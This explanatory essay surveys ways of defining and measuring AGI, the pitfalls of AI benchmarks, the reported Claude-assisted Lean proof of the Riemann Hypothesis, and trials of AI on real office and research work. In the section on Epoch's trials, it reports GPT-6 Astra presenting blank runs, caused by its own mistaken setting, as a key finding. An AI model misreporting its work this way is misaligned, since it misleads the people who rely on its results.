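Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) do supply a list of tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from psychology. Over more than a century, psychologists gave people many kinds of mental test and studied which scores tended to rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises the results as a hierarchy. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes this hierarchy as having general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

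Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into ten domains worth 10 points each and divided the points among narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2 points each. GPT-4 scored 4 in mathematics, with 2 points for arithmetic, 1 each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus. GPT-5 got full marks.

| Domain | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
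|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
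| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |

The totals are plain sums. Adding up the first three domains in the table, then the next four, then the last three gives:

GPT-4: 18 + 6 + 3 = 27%

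GPT-5: 29 + 15 + 13 = 57%

Of the 30 points between them, 10 came from images and sound, which GPT-4 as tested could not handle at all. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing, and none came from memory storage.

The 57% is the score of a model from August 2025, so it would be wrong to quote it as the score of today's systems. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, still took its scores for a frontier model from this table. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and leave people to grade systems by hand, so anyone can produce a newer score, but two graders may reach different totals.

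The theory is useful for settling arguments about AGI because psychologists worked out the abilities before the dispute began, so a developer can't drop the domains in which its system does badly without being noticed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging AGI claims, credits the definition with this advantage. It adds that covering ten domains is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions, and that the AI researchers themselves chose the weights and adapted the tests.

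Those choices affect the score. One standard list of the theory's broad abilities has 16 entries, including smell and touch, and treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two domains. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

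### A profile instead of a score

Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten parts, but they don't add them up into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

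In their procedure, testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The questions are private, so the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party checks the results. Then a large group of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want this group to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the US). Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile, such as the 98th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning.

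On this view, a system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half of the group in each one, and should do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the group. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks, because no sample contains the full range of human ability.

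Being above the median in all ten faculties is a harder standard than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it (one half multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but a typical adult still falls below the median in at least one.

The framework's great strength is its comparison of AI with real people, but so far that comparison is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems. They see large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

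### One system, several verdicts

A system could outperform every living mathematician and 95% of skilled adults at most other mental tasks, yet forget everything when a conversation ends. If it learned the layout of a company's accounts on Monday, somebody would have to explain them again on Tuesday.

On Morris and colleagues' scale, the system is Superhuman at the narrow task of mathematics. As a general system, it looks like Expert AGI because it is above the 90th percentile on most tasks. But Morris and colleagues also call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. They leave open whether lasting learning is compulsory, in which case the system wouldn't qualify as Expert AGI, or just one task among hundreds, in which case it would.

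Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it AGI, because they require a score of 100% and it would get only 90% even with full marks in the other nine domains. They warn that such a system would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'" despite its high score.

Under Burnell and colleagues' procedure, the weakness should appear in the profile under learning and memory. But it could be hidden, because their memory faculty also includes general knowledge. A system with encyclopedic knowledge and no memory of the previous day could score near the human median for memory if a tester averaged its scores for the two.

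Whether the system meets OpenAI's economic definition depends on how people organise their work. It could qualify if most economically valuable work consists of assignments that fit into one session, but it does not if most of that work depends on knowing the clients, the colleagues and what has gone wrong before. A company could also change the result by writing better instructions for each assignment.

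The notes that today's chatbots save might be enough for some of the memory tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day. Burnell and colleagues would count built-in notes as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such workarounds. They call long inputs and search tools "capability contortions", which use a strength to cover a weakness and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

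The 90% is misleading because strong domains make up for an empty one. A second, more even system could get the same total:

| System | Nine of the domains | Long-term memory storage | Total | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant but forgetful | 10 each | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Good at everything | 9 each | 9 | 90% | 9 |

A minimum rule distinguishes them because it uses each system's worst result. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a strict version. For each family of abilities, the tester takes the system's lowest result across the sets of tests, and the system reaches a level only if every family's lowest result clears the threshold for that level. With a threshold of 5 points, such a rule would have passed GPT-5 in five domains of the Hendrycks table and failed it in five, which gives a different impression from "57% of the way to AGI".

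The minimum rule would penalize a deaf adult for scoring close to zero in auditory processing, though nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. One badly designed test could also make a good system fail. A minimum makes sense for abilities that most work depends on, and lasting memory is a strong candidate, but each ability needs its own justification. A total of exactly 100% can't hide a zero, because reaching it requires full marks in everything.

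### Where superintelligence begins

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in whom the system has to beat. Morris and colleagues require only that it outperform every individual human across a wide range of tasks. Soares and Yudkowsky use a stricter definition in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reserve the term for AI that neither individuals nor real groups of people could compete with in any practically important domain. They use "superhuman AI" for a system that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals but may still lose to them at a few tasks.

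Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete standard. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must take a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, they could build a superintelligence themselves and have it do the task, so no machine could ever be said to beat them.

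The same report leans on a mathematical measure that comes close to taking "any task" literally. Shane Legg, one of its co-authors, devised it with Marcus Hutter, another of them:

Score of a system = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over every task that a computer could in principle carry out. V is the average reward the system earns on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so each extra bit halves the task's weight. Nobody can run this test, because there are infinitely many tasks and no general method for calculating K. Genewein and colleagues use it only to argue that intelligence is a continuum with no sharp line at the human level. The score is an average, so it too can be high even when the system scores zero on some tasks.

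### Whether machines have general intelligence to measure

All these frameworks borrow from the study of human beings, and some scientists think that is a mistake. *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, an article in Scientific American, quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." In her view, different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term.

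Psychologists who believe in general intelligence point out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single number per person, called the "general factor", typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores. This pattern is well established, but researchers disagree about its cause. It could come from one underlying capacity, or from many separate abilities that overlap or help one another to develop.

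*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for the same pattern in language models. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor accounted for 92% of the differences on four benchmarks. Among four models from after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, it accounted for only 64%. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models have begun to specialise. He also calls the results provisional, which is warranted because with four models the largest factor accounts for at least a third of the differences whatever the scores are. The earlier 92% may be inflated as well, because newer models were better than older ones at everything and developers had trained them on overlapping text.

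If the general factor is weak in machines, a high score in mathematics is weak evidence of how well a system will plan or remember. Human tests may also measure something different when a model takes them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that language models' rankings on human psychological tests did not match their rankings by behaviour on corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

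This objection is a bigger problem for any single AGI score than for the idea of AGI. A system could be good at nearly everything, and replace an accountant, by having many unrelated skills. Dhar and colleagues make this argument formally. They drop the assumption of one underlying intelligence and measure generality directly, as performance over a broad and changing set of tasks. They also want to measure how performance falls as tasks get harder, because two systems can have the same average even if one fails at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest.

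### Claims that AGI has arrived

In 2023, some people were already arguing that chatbots were AGI because generality is what counts and chatbots could discuss almost anything. Morris and colleagues replied that a system also has to be good at what it does.

Four academics at the University of California San Diego and the University of Virginia made the most prominent recent version of the claim. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They assess AI as we assess people, by accumulating evidence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal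 results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, since few humans reach it either.

The argument is right that a test almost every human fails can't be a test of human-level intelligence. Its step from evidence to conclusion is weaker, because we can infer less about a machine than about a person from the same evidence. When a person wins a mathematics medal, we can safely assume that she will remember the ceremony next week, because in people these abilities go together. But the Hendrycks table shows a model with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

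The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He argues that benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them does not entail general intelligence. His definition of AGI includes resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, so he sets a higher bar on one of the five choices, how often the system has to succeed. Genewein and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues on narrower grounds, over how many tasks a system may fail. They too compare AI with ordinary people, and they accept that current models are superhuman in many respects, but in June 2026 they judged these models "not yet general enough".

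The argument returned in September 2026 over GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. Such disputes rely heavily on benchmarks, and the Hendrycks table helps to show how much a single benchmark can prove. ARC-AGI, a well-known set of abstract puzzles, falls under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points, so perfect reasoning would have raised its total only from 57% to 60%. Anyone who calls a newer model AGI has to show how many of the other 40 points it gained and which tools it had during the tests.

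Some of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has depended on how AGI is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the profit threshold in the companies' contract because the iPhone has also earned billions without being intelligent. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Microsoft would keep receiving its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so. The announcement named neither the experts nor the test they would use. A panel that adopted Chen and colleagues' first two tiers could have approved a system immediately. A panel that required a 100% score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would have rejected the same system, and Microsoft would have kept receiving its share.

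## What current systems already do better than people

Current AI systems do best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and their most striking results are in mathematics. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of 50 research-level problems. The best score at the time was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

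That is a clear pass, and it shows that Astra can reach answers that specialists found hard to work out. But Astra was graded against an answer key, not compared with people who sat the same test, so the result doesn't show what share of mathematicians it would beat. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which collects questions from specialists in many fields, are also hard to compare with human ability. No individual could answer all of it, so a system can outscore every living person overall and still do worse than a chemist on the chemistry questions.

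ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, has a clearer human baseline. It puts a system into small interactive environments without instructions, and the system has to discover what to do. People can solve all of the environments. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

### Three ways a score can mislead

On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that manages a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, and the higher one from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's input.

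The harness made a difference of 37 points, more than the 33 points between Opus 5's score and Astra's lower one. The lower score, 62.7%, is the right one for comparing Astra with another company's model, and the foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with its maker's best software. A headline that compares one company's score with special software to another's without it is not making a fair comparison.

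Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Epoch's corrected version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of problems across its tiers, so the 5% and the 97.6% don't come from exactly the same test. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, a system passes a task if its code passes a set of tests. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 82 (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

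Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every task correctly, but not in the way the tests demanded, could score as low as 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. There is no simple way to correct for both faults.

The third issue is saturation, when the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. On a set of 43 problems, each problem is worth 2.3 percentage points, so a system with 42 right answers may just have been luckier than one with 41. Two near-perfect scores also don't show whether one system could solve much harder problems than the other. Epoch launched Tier 4 and declared it saturated fourteen months later, after Astra's result.

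A model can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, and nobody can say the problem was too easy. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* links Silicon Valley's sudden interest in one such problem partly to the saturation of ordinary benchmarks. AI had already been solving open problems for half a year. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture in geometry in May, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids in September, and a month later it released 706 results at once. The title refers to the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that followed.

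### What the Riemann Hypothesis says

A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and nobody can predict exactly where the next one will fall, but mathematicians can estimate how many there are below a given number. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a method that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

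The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how large that error can get. Let P(x) be the true number of primes up to x and G(x) Gauss's estimate. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards:

|P(x) − G(x)| < √x × ln x / (8 × 3.1416)

For one million, the right-hand side is about 550, well above 129. For one trillion, it is about 1.1 million. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, so the estimate can be off by at most 0.003%.

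Riemann stated his conjecture in terms of the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … and which he extended to complex numbers, which have a "real" and an "imaginary" part. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. These zeros matter because each one adds a wave to the error in the estimated number of primes up to x, and the wave grows like x raised to the power of the zero's real part. When x is one trillion, a real part of ½ gives a scale of one million. A single zero with a real part of 0.6 would give about 16 million, and the gap would widen for larger x.

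Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many had proved results that hold only if it is true. A proof makes all of those results unconditional. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that it has no immediate practical effect.

### Six weeks with Claude

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He said the proof also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a whole family of similar functions. Instead of a paper, he released 17,374,215 lines of computer code in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

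The dates in the same article come from the note. Serious work began on 6 October, the day OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that allows the zeros to lie in a wider region. Alpöge and Claude tried several methods during October. They made a breakthrough on 15 November by combining some of them, and reached the generalized version the next day.

Alpöge says he chose the direction. He had a simplified version of the problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me".

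The main example concerns a proof by the mathematician Stepanov of a related statement in a different number system. Stepanov used objects that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge says this line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", in a passage quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

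Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was no expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz still thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role. He compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", a remark quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

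This account comes only from the mathematician, who works for the company that sells Claude. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, relaying the Washington Post, notes that it was unclear how much he and Claude had each contributed and how much computing they had used. The announcement didn't name the version of Claude. So the evidence supports the claim that a specialist working with Claude did what no specialist had managed alone. We don't know whether Claude could have done it with a weaker mathematician or on its own.

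People may have been close to proving the theorem too. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, became public. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised his doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps. But Masullo said it was in no state to submit, and Mowshowitz describes it as far from ready. If the draft holds up, it should be compared with the other route to the same theorem, which took six weeks.

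### How anyone can trust 17 million lines

No person could read the code in a reasonable time, but nobody needs to, because Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A small part of Lean called the kernel starts from a few basic axioms and rejects any step that doesn't follow. The kernel works nothing like a language model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls it "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless".

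A Lean proof can still go wrong. The code might prove a statement subtly different from the intended one, or assume something it should prove. The checker might have a bug, or the files might contain malicious code that tampers with the check. Volunteers began ruling out these problems within hours, and on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof.

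The volunteers also checked that Alpöge's code proves the right statement. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed the definition to suit the proof. The volunteers put this statement in its own file and compared it with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, using two separate tools, and the two matched exactly.

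Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check for hidden assumptions. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind those theorems and found no errors.

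A flaw in Lean's own logic was still possible. Two of the other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, where malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Andrew Sutherland of MIT rebuilt the whole project on an isolated machine and got an export that matched in all 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

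The work has now had more checking than most published theorems ever get. Some press reports missed this, including Giella (2026), *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, which still described the work as unchecked on 23 November, two days after the Lean statement. The status of the $1 million prize for a solution is also no guide to whether the work is correct, because the Clay Mathematics Institute awards it only after publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

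### A proof without an explanation

The checkers established that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians had mostly assumed that already and wanted to know why. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that no human understands the proof yet. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

The proof's length was the lesser obstacle. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two shorter versions: one of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable one of about 300,000. Both passed independent checks. Alpöge had claimed that the written argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) repeated this as fact. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann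 hypothesis* (2026), he later said he had been joking and apologised.

The overall plan is now fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two well-known steps. The estimate is that certain weighted sums over primes stay small throughout long stretches of numbers. A zero with a real part above ½ would produce a disturbance too big for those stretches, so no such zero can exist. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros with a real part below ½, so every remaining zero must have a real part of exactly ½.

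People's understanding stops at the hard estimate. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, which summarises Rubinstein's account, the central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. Together, these properties can force a number to be zero, since zero is the only multiple of 1,000 strictly between −1,000 and 1,000. How the long chain of theta lifts produces such objects is much harder to explain. Rubinstein's own guide, a 265-page draft he wrote with help from Claude and two other AI systems, reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026) offers mathematicians a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, and states plainly that one arithmetic bound is missing from it.

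Others say they have gone further. srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that a group in Zagreb used its own AI platform to turn the entire code into an article, which the group believes was the first. Two more write-ups are 1,155 and 1,687 pages long. Root.cz cautions that AI did much of the work on these long versions and that no person has fully reviewed them. An explanation is not yet useful if nobody has followed it. But Alpöge's note and Holtz's paper appeared less than two weeks apart, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had already worked through the October proof of that hypothesis.

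### Whether superintelligence is arriving

Two days after the announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". His argument is worth examining carefully because many people reached the same conclusion with less reasoning.

Wang's argument starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to ace the AIME, the American high-school exam on which o1 had scored 74%. He thinks the hardest AIME problems already demanded more intelligence than everyday engineering or business does. AI couldn't yet do those jobs because it lacked knowledge of each field and the ability to act, and developers spent the next two years supplying both. Now AI has proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which he considers harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field. He concludes that a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back in any field. Business Today's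 *'Superintelligence is...'* sets out these steps. Wang says the remaining work is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He considers AI research easier than the Riemann Hypothesis too, so he expects AI to automate it and then improve itself at superhuman speed.

The argument works only if difficulty is a single scale, so that a system that can do the hardest tasks can also do the easier ones. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but the evidence that the same holds for language models is weak. The history of AI has many counterexamples, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist but can't run a laboratory. Wang could fairly reply that AlphaFold does only one thing, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes code and answers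 emails. That makes his case stronger than it would be for a specialised theorem prover, but it doesn't show how well Claude does those other things.

The remaining obstacles on Wang's list are also bigger than he suggests. A cancer drug still needs a trial, and a smarter researcher doesn't make patients' bodies respond faster. Know-how also takes time to develop. On Wang's own timeline, developers needed two years after the AIME result to get AI to "nearly" solve coding, where a program can run the tests and give quick feedback. There is little reason to expect faster progress in fields without such feedback. And if every failure outside mathematics counts as a lack of know-how, none of those failures can count as evidence against the claim that AI has enough intelligence.

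Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, replied that proving a conjecture differs from inventing a framework. Alpöge and Claude had a fixed target, which Riemann had stated in 1859 and other mathematicians had written in Lean, and they could check any attempted proof by computer. Someone inventing a framework has no such target or check. Riemann's geometry of curved spaces did not end in a theorem that a computer could check, and its value became clear only when others built on it, most famously Einstein in his theory of gravity. A superintelligence would have to be better than people at that kind of work too.

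Wilson's distinction is sound, but the Riemann proof may belong partly to both sides of it. In March, long before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Jonathan Keating of Oxford recognised many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The ideas in the new proof looked "completely different" to him at first glance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. If he is right, Claude may have helped to invent part of a framework while working towards a fixed target.

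The test is whether the ideas work elsewhere, and there is one early sign that they do. On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of zeta functions. But its proof assumes three outside results, and somebody still has to confirm that it states them correctly. It will take longer to learn whether mathematicians start using chains of theta lifts on problems unrelated to Riemann's.

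A narrower version of Wang's claim holds up better against these objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes building better AI. His argument assumes only that enough tasks can be marked reliably, not that intelligence is a single quantity. Understanding AI, by contrast, raises the possibility that systems which solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be true, because a wedding plan can't be checked like a proof or tried out repeatedly.

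## What current systems still do worse

A program can check a mathematical proof, but it can't grade a wedding plan or much of the other work people do for a living. To test AI on such work, testers have to give it the actual tasks and have experienced people judge the results by the standard they would apply to a competent employee. This is slow and expensive, so the samples are small. The results look very different from those in mathematics.

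### Six models at a research institute

Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, tested AI on its own staff's work three times in 2026. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the February test, for which researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done, most of them his own. The agents he tested failed all three, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

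In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model's work was scored against a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

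Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it, so neither model can be counted as two-thirds of an employee. Part of the reason is that the chance of missing at least one requirement grows with the number of requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a system meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten in only 1.3% of attempts. The requirements also differ in difficulty. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

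In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, and 22% of the runs returned no answer as a result. Astra then reported these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Any employee might set the limit too low, but a good one would ask why so many runs came back empty.

The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at picking up a pattern from examples. Epoch showed Fable 5.1 many graphics in Epoch's house style and asked it to make a new one. Fable put so much information in its chart that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one.

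By 17 November, Epoch had also tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six include the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

These trials come from one small institute whose staff do an unusual kind of work. Epoch also removed a basic charting task before publishing the October results, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a trial drops each task once AI can do it, its results will show AI failing for as long as any task is left. So it matters how many tasks remain and how much of the staff's time they take up.

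### Research and strategic judgment

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar divide, on a larger scale, between clearly defined and open-ended work. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, examined the agents that AI companies use internally. When progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding an existing program or finding security holes, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of how an opponent would act.

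In an Anthropic exercise, teams of specialists worked with Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another concerned rare earths. Most participants, 13 of 16 in the first and 14 of 16 in the second, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report from this exercise or earlier ones had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, it cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was.

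A specialist can catch these mistakes and still save weeks of work, but someone who can't tell a new idea from an old one has no way of knowing which parts of a fluent report to distrust.

### Tests of paid work

Broader tests cover more occupations but use simpler tasks. The best known is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 and which covers 44 occupations in nine economic sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks. In one, the system plays a police firearms training coordinator who has to write a report on buying new rifles. Experts compare the system's work with a person's, without knowing which is which, and rate the system's as better, as good or worse. Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in the first round, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

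Scores have risen a long way since, but they have to be read with care. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, lists 2026 models on the original tasks and on an extension that it built itself:

| Model | Original GDPval tasks | Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
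| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

Every model does worse on the extension, which could simply mean that its tasks are harder. The order is more revealing. Fable 5 comes last on the original tasks and first on the new ones, which suggests that some developers have tuned their models to the public test. (Mercor has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells the alternative.)

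OpenAI has moved on to GDPval v2, an internal benchmark with longer assignments based on projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The article gives no absolute score, so the gain could be from roughly 30% to 36% or from 85% to 91%, which would mean very different things.

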